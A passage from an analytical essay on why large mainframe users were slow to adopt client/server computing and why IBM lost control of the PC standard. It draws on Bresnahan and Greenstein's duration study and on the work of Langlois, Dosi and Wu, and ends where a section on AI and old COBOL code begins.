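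This kind of caution hurt IBM, the established supplier, because customers who were nervous about both the new technology and being stuck with the old one did not order from anyone.

### Seven explanations for a slow change

Bresnahan and Greenstein's 1996 study followed the change itself, using yearly surveys by the research firm Computer Intelligence. The study covered 12,545 sites that used a mainframe in 1989, close to 60 per cent of all such users in the United States, and tracked each site until 1994 or until it left the survey.

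They tested seven explanations for why some sites moved sooner than others. No survey asked managers about their motives, so they used a proxy for each explanation, something measurable that should be associated with it. Most proxies came from the list of about thirty important programs that a typical site reported in 1989.

| Explanation | Expected pattern | Proxy | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest benefit | Complex sites move first because they gain most | Share of database and communications software | The opposite |
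| Size | Small sites move first | Number and power of mainframes | No clear effect |
| Supplier lock-in | Sites tied to their mainframe's maker start and finish last | Share of bought software that came from that maker | Slower start, no clear delay in finishing |
| Software supply | Sites move when sellers offer new versions of their programs | Whether the software came from large or niche sellers | Supported |
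| Obstruction | Computing departments delay to protect their position | Share of software written in-house | Slower start at complex sites, no delay in finishing |
| Site-specific programs | Sites need time to rewrite their own software | Share of software written in-house | Weakly preferred to obstruction |
| Co-invention | Complex sites move last because they have most to reorganise | Scientific software at one extreme, complex in-house systems at the other | Supported |

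Bresnahan and Greenstein inferred from a site's hardware whether it had adopted client/server computing. The surveys had no question about this because people disagreed about what the term meant. Their broad definition counted every minicomputer and workstation under the computing department's control as a server. Their narrow definition counted mostly machines that ran at least five kinds of software, because a machine with only one job was probably not acting as a server.

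| Reached by 1994 | Broad definition | Narrow definition |
|---|---|---|
| First new server | 7,515 sites (60%) | 5,316 sites (42%) |
| At least 5 MIPS of new server capacity | 5,409 sites (43%) | 3,532 sites (28%) |
| Last mainframe removed | 1,857 sites (15%) | 1,857 sites (15%) |

The percentages are shares of the original 12,545 sites, but 2,549 of those had left the survey by 1994 because they closed, moved their computing elsewhere or stopped answering. Some may have reached a milestone after leaving. If all the sites that removed their last mainframe were still in the survey in 1994, the 15 per cent becomes about 19 per cent of the remaining sites.

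On either definition, many more sites had started switching to servers than had finished. Under the broad definition, the most common arrangement in 1994 was to have both a mainframe and servers. Total mainframe capacity was still growing, though more slowly than before, as companies put new work on servers and left old work on mainframes.

### Which sites were slow, and why

To compare the explanations, Bresnahan and Greenstein used duration models, which estimate how long a site will take to reach a milestone given what it was like in 1989. A site that left the survey in 1991 without a server counts as taking longer than that, so its record still contributes something. The models also let the chance of moving rise or fall over the years, because client/server systems were improving. If two sites differ by an amount *x* in some characteristic and the estimated effect is *b*, then

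expected time for the first site ÷ expected time for the second = exp(*bx*).

At sites with complex database and communications systems, *b* for software written in-house was 0.59 on the broad definition. A site whose share of in-house software was 25 percentage points higher than a similar site's therefore took about 16 per cent longer to get its first server (exp(0.59 × 0.25) ≈ 1.16), or about 10 per cent longer on the narrow definition. At sites with simple systems, in-house software made no detectable difference.

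In-house software did not delay the removal of the last mainframe at either kind of site. A computing department trying to protect its old skills should have resisted this step most, because it meant losing the machine it understood. Bresnahan and Greenstein therefore rejected obstruction as an explanation. They thought it more likely that these sites needed time to learn how to rewrite their own programs and could then move. They describe their preference for this explanation as weak, and it should be, because a department might also resist for two years and then lose the argument.

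Their case against supplier lock-in is similar. Sites with a lot of software from their mainframe's maker did start switching later, so those ties had an effect, but these sites were not clearly slower to finish. The delays in finishing came from software that independent companies had written for only one maker's mainframes. Many of these companies were small, sold to a narrow market, and often could not afford to rewrite their products. IBM and the other large sellers could, and by the mid-1990s IBM's own programs ran on most kinds of server, so if IBM had meant its software to lock customers in, it did not do so for long.

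The differences between kinds of work were larger. A site with a typical concentration of scientific software got its first server about 13 per cent sooner than one with none. The gap between scientific sites and those with complex in-house systems, or with a lot of standard business software, was more than 25 per cent. The estimates for removing the last mainframe show the same pattern but are less precise, because few sites had removed theirs.

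Industries followed much the same order. Oil and gas, chemicals, electrical equipment and instruments, where many of the users were engineers, started and finished early. Banks, insurers and state and local governments started and finished late. Bresnahan and Greenstein put about 20 per cent of sites in the leading group of industries, 35 per cent in the middle group and 45 per cent in the slow group.

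An engineer who moves a calculation to a smaller machine changes very little about anyone else's job. In an insurance company, thousands of people may depend on the claims system, which also determines who approves what and who reports to whom. The insurer had more to gain from a system that was easier to use, but it also had far more to redesign. Because engineers switched first, the insurer could learn little from them about its own kind of problem.

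### Running the old and new systems together

A company that decided to move off its mainframe usually ran the old and new systems on the same work until it trusted the new one, a practice known as parallel running. This could mean many months of duplicate equipment and software costing hundreds of thousands of dollars a year.

An invented example shows why a company might pay for that. Suppose an insurer's new claims system has a one-in-ten chance of failing badly in its first six months, and a failure without a backup would cost $5 million. Keeping the old system running during that time costs $300,000 and prevents the loss. The insurer is paying $300,000 to avoid an expected loss of $500,000, which is worthwhile even for an owner who can't be fired. It is worthwhile as long as the chance of failure is above 6 per cent.

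Parallel running was also common before client/server computing. In the 1994 study, about half of the increases in the number of mainframes at a site were reversed after a year, which suggests companies were keeping an old mainframe while they tested its replacement. Between 8 and 11 per cent of sites went through something like this in a typical year from the mid-1980s to 1993.

It is less clear whether periods of parallel running got shorter. Bresnahan and Greenstein concluded from their statistical model that, over time, sites were removing mainframe capacity sooner after adding servers. Their raw counts do not obviously support this. In 1988–90 they recorded 273 quick changes and 84 slow ones, in which mainframe capacity did not fall until a year after the servers arrived. In 1992–94 they recorded 167 quick changes and 165 slow ones.

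A frightened manager would also like parallel running, since it lets the company return to the old system. But in the payoff model, fear makes the manager reject the better product, whereas here the company has bought the new system and is paying extra to make sure it works.

### Where this leaves fear of blame

None of these studies measured fear of blame directly. Bresnahan and Greenstein came closest, using the share of software written in-house to look for computing departments that protected their own position. But a programmer who fears that a new system will make their skills worthless has a different worry from a manager who buys from IBM to avoid blame if the system fails.

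The main finding could also partly reflect managers' fear of blame. A failed reservation system embarrasses its manager in front of the whole company, while a failed engineering calculation may annoy only a few people. If managers at complex sites had more to redesign and also expected more blame for failure, both would delay them, and the estimated effect of redesign would include the delay caused by fear. Because the method compares sites with one another, it would not detect a fear that all managers shared equally.

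Buyers may therefore still have chosen IBM to avoid blame, as premise 1 of the argument holds, but the records give less reason to believe they did. Switching costs, rather than the timidity implied by the saying, explain much of their loyalty. When federal offices had to convert their programs anyway, IBM gained no advantage from being the existing supplier. The unexplained premium on IBM's brand may partly reflect fear, but it may also reflect good service and anything else customers liked about the company.

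According to Premise 2, that caution slowed the spread of better technology. Large mainframe sites were certainly slow to change to client/server computing, but the evidence suggests this was mainly because of the work involved. If so, braver managers would have sped up the change only a little, and some of them would have installed systems that were not ready. It is also doubtful that client/server computing was the better technology for a bank in 1991, when banks could not yet buy the tools to make it reliable.

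The sample also makes the change look slower than it was for organisations in general. Every site in it had a mainframe in 1989, so it excludes companies that started later and went straight to client/server computing. Bresnahan and Greenstein thought that new sites tended to choose client/server systems because they had no old programs to convert and no established routines to redesign. The 15 per cent of sites that had removed their last mainframe by 1994 therefore show how fast existing users gave up the old technology. Client/server computing could spread faster among companies that had never owned a mainframe.

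## Why IBM lost its lead

Between the mid-1980s and 1993, IBM lost control of the personal computer standard it had set. It also lost much of its mainframe profit, though it remained the leading mainframe maker throughout. Premise 3 of the argument is that IBM fell because of the same caution its customers showed. Whether that is right depends on what IBM's managers decided in those years, and why.

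### Decisions by committee

By the late 1970s, any important dispute at IBM could end up before the Corporate Management Committee, a small group of top executives. A manager who disliked another division's plan could take the matter there, and a presentation to the committee could make or ruin a career. The process was slow, but mainframe customers liked the machines it produced, which were reliable and ran their existing programs.

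IBM designed the 4300, a smaller computer, to compete with DEC's VAX minicomputer. The mainframe division insisted that the new machine keep some mainframe technology, while the designers wanted advances that ruled out full compatibility. IBM priced it below its mainframes but above the VAX. *Schumpeterian Competition and Diseconomies of Scope* (Bresnahan, Greenstein and Henderson, 2012) describes the 4300 as a compromise between IBM's divisions that customers largely rejected. Many IBM managers agreed, which made them willing to handle the next small computer differently.

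### The personal computer of 1981

Small firms had been selling personal computers since 1975, mostly to hobbyists and home users, and IBM had ignored them. By the end of the 1970s, the spreadsheet program VisiCalc and the word processor WordStar had given office workers a reason to want a personal computer, and many of those offices belonged to IBM's customers. The Living Computers museum page *IBM Personal Computer* puts total sales of personal computers at $1 billion by 1980.

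An IBM group in Boca Raton, Florida, had studied every personal computer on the market. In 1980 its leader, Bill Lowe, asked the committee for permission to build one. He argued that the industry was a loose collection of young firms and that IBM's professional selling and servicing would make a large difference. He also said that "we can't do this within the culture of IBM" (quoted in Langlois 2024, *Memes and Myths of Antitrust*).

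The chief executive, Frank Cary, had the group report directly to him and gave it about a year to produce a design. Senior managers could still object to the project, but under a new rule they had to travel to headquarters immediately, possibly the next day, to defend their objections. Nobody brought an objection to the committee for the next year.

The group bought its processor from Intel and most other parts from outside suppliers, and it published technical details so that other firms could write programs and make accessories. It sold the machine through Sears and the ComputerLand chain as well as through IBM's sales force. The owner of CP/M, the leading operating system, worried that IBM would learn his secrets, so IBM turned to Microsoft, which then had 32 people. To supply IBM, Microsoft bought an operating system that copied CP/M's design. IBM's first word processor for the PC came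 from a man known as Captain Crunch, notorious for hacking the telephone network.

Although this group's managers expected large sales, even they gave the committee an official forecast of only about 200,000, roughly the number of IBM installations in the world, because they did not dare to present a higher one. The first models eventually sold several million.

Buyers' preference for a familiar supplier did much to help IBM succeed with a new technology, the personal computer. According to *The IBM PC, Part 2* (2026), buyers were waiting for a standard, and IBM's reputation and advertising made its machine the most convincing candidate. In 1983 IBM sold 670,000 PCs, slightly more than Apple's total, and had 26 per cent of the market. By 1984 its PC business had revenues of over $4 billion and, as an independent company, would have been the third-largest computer maker in the world.

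### How the PC unit lost its independence

IBM's PC unit took risks, so some of its products were bound to fail. In 1983 it launched the PCjr, a smaller machine for the home. The PCjr cost too much for most families, was not fully compatible with the ordinary PC, and had a tiny keyboard that people inside and outside IBM ridiculed. Its sales would have pleased a small PC maker, but the press wrote about the machine throughout 1984, and its public failure gave critics inside IBM an argument against the unit's independence.

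The PC/AT, the more powerful model released in 1984, then suffered from faulty hard drives. The unit had bought them from a single supplier, and other divisions pointed out that IBM's rules required a second source for important parts. They argued that such failures damaged the reputation for reliability that mainframe sales depended on. IBM's sales staff also complained that they earned no commission on PCs that Sears sold to their customers.

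IBM took back control of the unit in steps. In 1983 the company renamed it the Entry Systems Division and ended its direct reporting line to the chief executive, by then John Opel. Its director, Philip Donald Estridge, began spending several days a week at headquarters to get approval for its plans. In January 1985 another division took over sales to dealers, and IBM soon moved Estridge to a job that most observers considered a demotion. That June IBM moved 200 of the unit's executives from Florida to a site near headquarters.

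### The PS/2 and OS/2

From 1985, IBM's plans for new PCs went through the same consultation as its other products. The resulting machines were reliable, expensive and late. In 1986 Compaq, which made "clones" (computers that ran the same programs as IBM's), launched a PC with Intel's new 80386 processor before IBM had one. *The IBM PC*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that *Newsweek* called this a "calculated risk" because customers might prefer to wait for IBM. But by then, Langlois notes, other companies made more than half of the IBM-compatible computers sold.

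In April 1987 IBM replaced its whole PC range with the PS/2. The main change was the Micro Channel, a new design for the bus that connects a computer to its expansion cards. IBM had patented it heavily and expected clone makers to pay for licences. Managers of IBM's large systems valued the Micro Channel because it would help PCs use data stored on mainframes, but few PC buyers needed that yet, and their old expansion cards did not fit it. IBM also stopped selling the PC/AT, its best-selling model, in the United States.

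The plan looked stronger at the time than it does now. Steve Ballmer of Microsoft called the PS/2 the architecture for the next decade, and an analyst at the research firm Gartner said clone makers would have to match it to keep their corporate customers. But buyers stayed with the older design. In 1988 nine clone makers announced a faster bus that still accepted the old cards, and by 1994 IBM had lost first place in PC sales.

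This helps explain how cautious customers could both enrich IBM and hurt it. A company that owned hundreds of PC/ATs could keep its programs and cards by buying from Compaq, but would have to replace the cards if it bought a PS/2. The cautious choice was now the design that IBM had introduced in 1984 but no longer sold.

IBM had also been developing a new operating system, OS/2, with Microsoft. IBM's managers hesitated for years between relying on Microsoft and writing the software themselves, and the PC division no longer had an independent manager who could make quick deals. The mainframe division joined DEC in supporting Unix, a competing operating system, which made Microsoft more suspicious of IBM. The partnership broke up, and Microsoft's Windows became the industry standard in the early 1990s.

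### The losses of the early 1990s

Despite its troubles with PCs and a 27 per cent fall in earnings in 1986, IBM still earned $6 billion on revenues of almost $69 billion in 1990. It then lost billions of dollars between 1991 and 1993, including $8.1 billion in 1993. John Akers, chief executive since 1985, announced his resignation in January 1993. In March the company, which had long promised lifetime employment, made its first layoffs, and in April Louis Gerstner became the first chief executive from outside IBM.

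Most of this damage came from large systems. Customers were buying less mainframe capacity and putting new work on smaller machines, which IBM's large-systems managers had denied could happen throughout the 1980s. Bresnahan and colleagues say the competition came much more from makers of minicomputers and workstations than from PC makers. IBM had also moved its customers from leasing to buying in the early 1980s, which brought in cash quickly but reduced its later rental income.

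Controlling the PC standard might have reduced IBM's losses, given how much Intel and Microsoft earned from their parts of it, but it would not have kept customers buying mainframes. IBM's failure in PCs therefore explains, at best, part of the losses.

### Fear of harming existing sales

In 1962 Kenneth Arrow described what economists now call the replacement effect. A firm that earns money from an old product gains less from a new one than an entrant does, because some of the new sales replace its own old sales.

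Suppose a new computer would earn 60 and cost 30 to develop, but would reduce an incumbent's earnings from older products by 50. An entrant would gain 30 by developing it (60 − 30). The incumbent would lose 20 (60 − 30 − 50), so it doesn't develop it. But if an entrant will launch the computer anyway, the incumbent will lose the 50 whatever it does. It should then develop its own version if it can capture more than half of the new earnings. The replacement effect is therefore strongest when the incumbent thinks nobody else will act.

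Bresnahan and colleagues reject the replacement effect as an explanation for IBM's failure. If it were the cause, IBM would have stayed out of PCs or sold a deliberately weak one. Instead, its executives saw that PCs might replace the terminals people used to access mainframes, and they counted this as a reason to enter the market. They did not yet see the PC as a threat to mainframes themselves.

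They may dismiss IBM's fear of losing existing sales too completely. Later in the same work, when they compare IBM with Microsoft, they write that IBM changed the PC unit's strategy as it increasingly saw the PC as a threat to the mainframe business. That fear may therefore have had some influence by the mid-1980s, although their detailed history of those years is mostly about reputation and commissions.

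### Disruption

Clayton Christensen, a professor at Harvard Business School, offered a different reason why successful firms miss new technologies. He used the term "disruptive technology" for one that starts out worse for mainstream customers, serves other customers first, and improves until it takes the mainstream market. The incumbent's best customers say they don't want the early version, so its managers sensibly spend the money on something else. By the time those customers change their minds, entrants are far ahead. Christensen recommended giving the new technology to a separate unit that could be satisfied with small orders.

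The PC's first years fit this description well, since IBM's corporate customers had little use for a hobbyist's machine. But IBM entered the market soon after its customers became interested, used a separate unit, and outsold Apple within about two years, whereas the theory would lead us to expect it to arrive too late.

The firms that IBM displaced were young. Bresnahan (2004) points out in *Creative Destruction in the PC Industry* that within a few years of IBM's entry, the entrepreneurial companies that had led in personal computers, operating systems, spreadsheets and word processors had all lost their lead to other firms. DEC, which hobbyists admired far more than they admired IBM, also failed in PCs. It tried to improve on IBM's design at the expense of compatibility, and buyers rejected the result.

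Disruption better explains what happened to mainframes. Client/server systems were at first less dependable than mainframes, and scientific and engineering sites were early adopters. The systems then improved until they could do more of a company's ordinary work. The most dependent mainframe customers were still buying, so IBM's large-systems managers had little reason to believe that the others would leave.

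### Ways of working that no longer fit

Rebecca Henderson and Kim Clark argued in 1990 that established firms can fail even when they understand every part of a new product. Over time, a firm arranges its departments and the questions they ask each other around how the parts of its existing product fit together. When somebody combines familiar parts in a new way, the firm's engineers may not notice what has changed and keep solving the old problems.

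This reason alone does not explain IBM's failure, because the Boca Raton group did not treat the PC as a small mainframe at the start. It does closely fit IBM's conduct after 1985, when the company consulted every division, aimed for high margins and tried to make the PC proprietary, as it had done successfully with mainframes. Langlois emphasises this mismatch and describes IBM as badly designed to manage a technology it did not control.

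This does not explain why a company that had learned a better way of working gave it up after four successful years. Henderson later examined that question with Bresnahan and Greenstein.

### Diseconomies of scope

A firm has economies of scope when it can run two businesses together more cheaply than two separate firms could. For instance, Unilever sells ice cream and soap through the same distribution channel. Diseconomies of scope are costs that arise because one firm runs an old and a new business that must share something, such as a reputation. If *C* stands for cost, they exist when

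*C*(old and new together) > *C*(old alone) + *C*(new alone).

A firm can avoid some of these costs by keeping its businesses apart, for example by building a second factory or hiring a second sales force. But Bresnahan and colleagues argue that some assets are "necessarily shared" because outsiders see them as belonging to the whole firm. One of their examples is the insurer AIG, where the losses of one small unit in the 2008 financial crisis cut off credit to all the others, even those that were well run.

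IBM's reputation was an asset of this kind. Bresnahan and colleagues cite the saying that nobody was ever fired for choosing IBM as a sign of that reputation's strength. A data-processing manager who trusted IBM's name on a mainframe also saw it on the PCjr, and no reorganisation inside IBM could make that manager see the two as products of different companies.

Their model has four stages, which correspond roughly to these events:

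| Stage | What happens in the model | What happened at IBM |
|---|---|---|
| Search | An outside firm opens a new market | Small firms sold PCs from 1975, and office programs brought them into companies |
| Institute investment | The incumbent enters with assets it built for its old market | In 1980–81 a separate unit built a PC and sold it under IBM's name |
| Organisational experiment | Managers discover costs and conflicts they did not foresee | From 1981 to 1984 the PC succeeded, but its failures and sales methods angered other divisions |
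| Assess and resolve | The firm changes who controls the shared assets | From 1983 to 1985 IBM returned the unit to ordinary management |

The firm acts sensibly at every stage. When it enters the new market, it knows what reputation its old customers want, but it can only learn from experience what the new ones want. At first, sharing IBM's name with the PC business was nearly all gain, because both kinds of customer valued quality. But their other demands conflicted. Mainframe customers wanted IBM to consult them for years and then deliver predictable upgrades, while PC buyers wanted new models quickly and wanted them to work with other companies' products.

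A simplified version with invented numbers shows what this can cost. Let *x* be how fast-moving a firm's reputation is, from 0 (slow and thorough) to 1 (fast and experimental). The mainframe business earns 100 − 80*x*², so it does best at 0. The PC business earns 40 − 40(1 − *x*)², so it does best at 1. Two separate firms could each choose their own reputation and earn 140 between them. A single firm has to choose one value of *x* for both, and the best it can do is one-third:

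- mainframe business: 100 − 80 × (1/3)² ≈ 91
- PC business: 40 − 40 × (2/3)² ≈ 22

The total is about 113, which is 27 less than two separate firms would earn. The firm still gains from selling PCs, since mainframes alone would bring in only 100. But its PC business earns little more than half of what a specialised competitor does, even though every manager has chosen sensibly. If IBM's name were worth more than 27 to the PC business, one firm would still earn more than two. The name was plausibly worth that much in 1981, when buyers were unsure which PC to trust, but less plausibly in 1986, when they could buy a compatible machine from Compaq.

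In practice, the managers would not readily agree on one-third. Senior executives cannot write a contract that rewards each division for exactly what it adds to the whole company, so each division's managers have a reason to argue for the reputation that suits their own division. At IBM, the mainframe division was far more profitable, and its managers won the argument.

Bresnahan and colleagues stress that IBM was extremely well managed, not inert or a "dinosaur". It recognised the PC's importance, had the skills to make one and built a $4 billion business. In their view, the trouble came from decisions that protected IBM's greatest strength but made the PC division too slow and too proprietary for its market.

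Their evidence is strongest on the conflict, which several insiders and journalists described. It is weaker on whether the PC's failures hurt mainframe sales. They write that mainframe customers began to worry about IBM's quality in general, but in their detailed account most of the complaints come from other divisions, which had their own reasons to want control of the PC unit. Mainframe sales were booming in the mid-1980s, so any damage to IBM's reputation was probably small at that point, though executives may have been right to fear more serious damage.

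### Dosi's objection

In a reply published alongside this work, *Comment on "Schumpeterian Competition and Diseconomies of Scope"* (2012), the economist Giovanni Dosi praises the history and agrees that the mismatch between mainframes and PCs created diseconomies of scope. He thinks the more basic causes were what IBM had learned to do, how its managers saw the company and who held power in it, and that financial incentives were secondary.

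He most sharply criticizes the suggestion that IBM's choice was rational, comparing it to the reasoning of Dr Pangloss, the character in Voltaire's *Candide* who explains every disaster as being for the best. If an economist can always find some hidden cost that made a decision sensible, we learn very little by calling it sensible.

The comparison is somewhat unfair. Bresnahan and colleagues write that they cannot tell whether IBM's executives made a careful calculation, lost a wasteful political fight, or both. But one of their observations supports Dosi. They think the mainframe division was powerful in 1985 partly because the economy was strong and mainframe sales were booming, and that the division would have looked far worse if the conflict had come in 1978. The costs of sharing a reputation would have been much the same in either year, so the outcome seems to have depended a good deal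 on which division was stronger at the time.

Dosi also suggests an "IBM Holding" that would have owned both businesses without managing them together. He doubts that IBM could have accepted this, because it would have violated the company's idea of itself. Yet in January 1988 Akers divided much of IBM into five highly autonomous organisations, and he later hoped to spin off parts of the company. IBM could evidently consider the idea, though only after three disappointing years. A holding company would also have kept the problem of the name, since customers would still have seen "IBM" on both kinds of machine.

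### The antitrust cases

Some people attribute IBM's fall partly to the US government. The 1956 settlement required IBM to sell its machines and to license its patents at reasonable rates. The terms about punched cards seemed the most demanding at the time, but Thomas Watson Jr. accepted them readily because he thought the future lay in electronic computers.

The next case was a greater threat. In January 1969 the Justice Department accused IBM of illegally maintaining a monopoly in general-purpose computers and asked a court to break up the company. The trial began in 1975 and lasted six years. IBM called 856 witnesses, and its senior executives often spent more than half their time on the case during the 1970s. In January 1982 the department dropped the suit as "without merit".

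The legal scholar Tim Wu argues in *Tech Dominance and the Policeman at the Elbow* (2020) that the antitrust case changed IBM even though the government never won it. He describes a company with "antitrust phobia", where lawyers gained control over business decisions. He thinks this helps explain why IBM avoided exclusive contracts and never tried to buy Microsoft. The timing is plausible for the original agreement with Microsoft, which IBM first approached in 1980, during the trial.

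Langlois considers it a myth that fear of antitrust action led IBM to leave the PC's operating system to Microsoft. He argues that hardly anyone in 1980 expected the operating system of a hobbyist's machine to become so valuable, so IBM saw no harm in letting Microsoft keep it. He also points out that IBM bought 12 per cent of Intel in late 1982 to keep its supplier afloat. The purchase is weak evidence of how IBM viewed the antitrust risk in 1980, because the government had dropped its case by the time IBM made it.

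The PS/2 is better evidence against Wu's explanation. A company still afraid of looking like a monopolist would hardly have tried to charge its competitors licence fees for a new standard. Legal caution does not seem to have held back the original PC project much either. A journalist whom Wu quotes says that IBM's developers could not buy competitors' machines, yet the Boca Raton group knew every personal computer on the market in detail. The antitrust case may have helped Microsoft and the clone makers get started, but it does not explain why IBM ended the PC unit's independence three years after the case was over.

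### How much caution explains

Risk avoidance had its clearest effect between 1983 and 1985, when IBM put the PC unit back under ordinary management, partly to protect its reputation. Career risk may also have contributed to this decision. Critics attacked the unit for breaking IBM's rules as well as for failing, much as the nervous manager in the payoff model expects harsher treatment for an unusual failure. But nobody recorded the executives' reasons in enough detail to show how much career risk mattered.

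IBM's other important decisions were not especially cautious. Entering the PC market with outside parts and an unknown software company was bold. Withdrawing the PC/AT, a best-selling computer, in favour of an incompatible one was a large gamble that a more timid company would have avoided. The managers who denied that small machines could replace mainframes were overconfident, and they might have prepared for that possibility if they had feared it more.

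Premise 3 is therefore mostly wrong as stated, though the customers' caution was indirectly connected to IBM's. Because customers paid extra for a supplier they could trust, IBM had a very valuable reputation to protect, and protecting it made IBM's PC business less competitive. That probably contributed to IBM's loss of the PC standard. It explains much less of the financial losses of 1991 to 1993, which came mainly from customers finding they could do more of their work without a mainframe.

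## How long the displacement took, by five measures

Premise 4 of the argument is that the process took decades. IBM went from a large profit to a huge loss in three years, yet many of its customers still run mainframes more than thirty years later. Displacement means the loss of a leading position to a rival product or firm, and there are at least five ways to decide when it has happened:

1. **Technical standards.** Other firms decide which designs everybody's equipment must follow.
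2. **Profit and market value.** The firm starts losing money, or investors decide that it is worth much less.
3. **New purchases.** Customers spend their new money on a rival kind of product, whatever they do with the machines they already own.
4. **Retirement.** Customers switch the old machines off.
5. **The end of the firm.** It closes, or another company buys it.

### The dates for IBM

IBM lost control of the PC standard five to seven years after it launched its first PC in 1981. The range depends on whether the loss is dated to 1986, when other companies already made most of the compatible machines, or to 1988, when clone makers rejected the PS/2's design. IBM still controls the mainframe standard. Its z17, launched in 2025, belongs to the line of compatible mainframes that began with System/360 in 1964.

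Profit collapsed faster. IBM earned $6 billion in 1990 and lost $8.1 billion in 1993. But it was profitable again in 1994, so by this measure the displacement was also temporary.

New purchases shifted within about five years. In Bresnahan and Greenstein's study, 60 per cent of the sites that had a mainframe in 1989 had added a server by 1994, using the broader of its two definitions. Many customers later went back to buying mainframes as well. CRN Asia's *IBM's Hybrid Cloud and AI push powers major Q4 2025 growth* reports that IBM's mainframe revenue rose 48 per cent in 2025, to its highest level in about 20 years.

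Retirement has been much slower. About 15 per cent of the sites in the same study had removed their last mainframe by 1994. There is no equally good count for recent years, but IBM's chief executive wrote in *Arvind Krishna's Letter to IBM Investors* (2026) that customers with 85 per cent of installed mainframe capacity were keeping or increasing it.

That figure counts capacity, so it mostly reflects large customers. If ten banks owned 90 per cent of the capacity and a hundred small firms owned the rest, all the small firms could be planning to leave and the figure would still be 90 per cent. It also leaves out companies that switched off their mainframes years ago.

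As for the fifth measure, IBM still exists. It had revenue of $67.5 billion and net income of $10.6 billion in 2025.

| Measure | From | To | Time taken | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control of the PC standard | 1981: first IBM PC | 1986: others make most compatible PCs | 5 years | Langlois |
| Profit | 1990: $6 billion profit | 1993: $8.1 billion loss | 3 years | IBM's annual results |
| New purchases | 1989: all sites studied have a mainframe | 1994: 60% have added a server | 5 years, later partly reversed | Bresnahan and Greenstein; CRN Asia |
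| Retirement of mainframes | 1989: all sites studied have a mainframe | 1994: about 15% have removed the last one | Not complete in 2026 | Bresnahan and Greenstein; Krishna |
| End of the firm | – | – | Not yet | CRN Asia |

Premise 4 is therefore wrong for the first three measures. For the last two, "decades" is if anything too short.

A longer measure starts in 1965, when DEC began selling the PDP-8, its first successful minicomputer. Minicomputers were doing some of the mainframe's work in the 1970s. Counted from 1965, IBM's loss of profit took 28 years. This fairly measures how long a rival technology needed to become dangerous, but for most of those years IBM was growing and its customers had no good substitute for a large mainframe. Most of that time was spent making small computers good enough. Cautious buyers cannot have caused much of that delay, although they may have caused some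 by giving the makers of small computers less money to improve them.

IBM has declined most in size relative to the rest of the industry, which none of the five measures shows. Its revenue was almost $69 billion in 1990 and slightly less in 2025. American prices more than doubled over that period, so IBM's revenue fell by more than half after inflation, while the industry grew enormously.

### How sales can collapse while the machines keep running

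IBM's losses came so long before customers retired its machines because a supplier depends on new sales each year, and customers can keep using the machines they already own.

Suppose IBM's customers own 1,000 units of mainframe capacity. In an ordinary year they replace 100 units and add 150, so they buy 250. Then a promising new kind of system appears. The customers aren't ready to move to it, but they no longer want to put more money into the old kind, so they stop expanding. They now buy only the 100 replacements, and IBM's sales fall by 60 per cent. If they also decide to keep each machine for twenty years instead of ten, they buy only 50 units a year, and sales are 80 per cent below the original 250. In both cases, the customers are still running 1,000 units.

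In symbols, if *K* is the capacity that customers own, *g* the rate at which they expand it and *r* the share they replace each year, then

yearly sales = (*g* + *r*) × *K*.

The capacity in use, *K*, can stay the same while *g* falls to zero.

Profit falls by a larger percentage than sales because many of a supplier's costs stay the same when it sells less. If IBM earns 1 on each unit after the cost of making it, and spends 150 a year on research, factories and staff whatever it sells, a fall in sales from 250 units to 100 turns a profit of 100 into a loss of 50. At 50 units, the loss is 100.

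This example simplifies the waiting that Bresnahan and Greenstein found in the years before IBM's losses. Expansion actually fell less than in the example, but prices were also falling, so IBM earned less on what it did sell.

IBM had made itself more vulnerable to this in the early 1980s, when it moved customers from leasing machines to buying them. Leasing had tied its income to the machines in use, but after the change its income depended much more on new orders, which customers could stop almost at once. If customers had rented the 1,000 units for 0.25 each per year, IBM would have kept receiving 250 a year after they stopped expanding, at least until they started returning machines.

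The same arithmetic helps the supplier when customers start expanding again. This is one reason a supplier with a large installed base can recover quickly from losses that would put a company without one out of business.

### IBM from 1993 to 2025

Louis Gerstner took over in April 1993 and kept IBM together, though many people expected him to divide it into separate companies, as his predecessor had been preparing to do. He had been a large IBM customer as an executive at American Express, and he thought big organisations wanted somebody to make their different computers work together. He also cut mainframe prices and supported a move to cheaper chips, which gave customers a reason to keep the machines.

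The services business grew out of this. IBM's staff would now install, connect and run a customer's systems even if another company had made them. By the time Gerstner stepped down as chief executive in 2002, services brought in more revenue than hardware.

Client/server computing took sales from IBM, but it also created demand for this work. A company with servers, PCs, databases and networks from a dozen suppliers no longer had a single firm to call when something broke, and each supplier could blame the others. Many customers probably went to IBM's services division for much the same assurance they had once expected with a mainframe. If so, these buyers were still cautious after the move to client/server, and their caution helped rescue IBM.

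IBM stayed in the PC market long after it had stopped setting the standard. It agreed to sell its PC business to Lenovo, a Chinese manufacturer, in December 2004 and completed the sale in May 2005, about 17 years after the PS/2 had failed to win back the market. Dating the displacement by IBM's exit from PCs therefore gives a much longer answer than dating it by IBM's loss of control over the standard.

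Cloud computing later gave companies another alternative to the mainframe by letting them rent computing power over the internet instead of owning the machines. Amazon began selling it in 2006, and Microsoft and Google became its main competitors. IBM entered the market but never became one of the largest providers. In 2019 it paid $34 billion for Red Hat, whose software helps companies run the same programs in their own data centres and on several providers' clouds. In 2021 IBM spun off most of its business of running customers' systems, which had helped save it in the 1990s, as a separate company called Kyndryl.

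Krishna told investors that software had grown from about 25 per cent of IBM's business in 2018 to about 45 per cent in 2025. Part of that increase comes from selling other businesses, which raises software's share even if software sales stay the same. But IBM is quite different from the company that lost money in 1993. It has left PCs and much of the services work but kept the mainframe, whose decline caused most of those losses.

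### Digital Equipment

DEC was one of the first firms to take work away from the mainframe. By the fifth measure, its own displacement took a decade, from its height in 1988 to its sale to Compaq in 1998. IBM has not yet been displaced by that measure.

One plausible reason is that DEC sold many of its machines to laboratories and engineering departments, which could change systems fairly easily, while IBM's largest customers kept buying upgrades and software even in IBM's worst years. Two companies are too few to establish this, and DEC also made mistakes in PCs.

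Many of DEC's customers kept using its technology after the company was gone. Compaq, and then Hewlett-Packard after it bought Compaq in 2002, continued to support DEC's machines, and a firm called VMS Software still develops the operating system that DEC wrote for the VAX in the 1970s. A forecaster who used DEC's ten-year decline to estimate how long its customers took to switch would therefore get too short a time for many of them.

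### What AI has changed about old COBOL code

Most of the largest mainframe customers have a lot of software in COBOL, a business programming language from 1959. Many of the people who wrote that software have retired, and the documentation is often out of date, so a bank that wants to leave the mainframe must first find out what its programs do.

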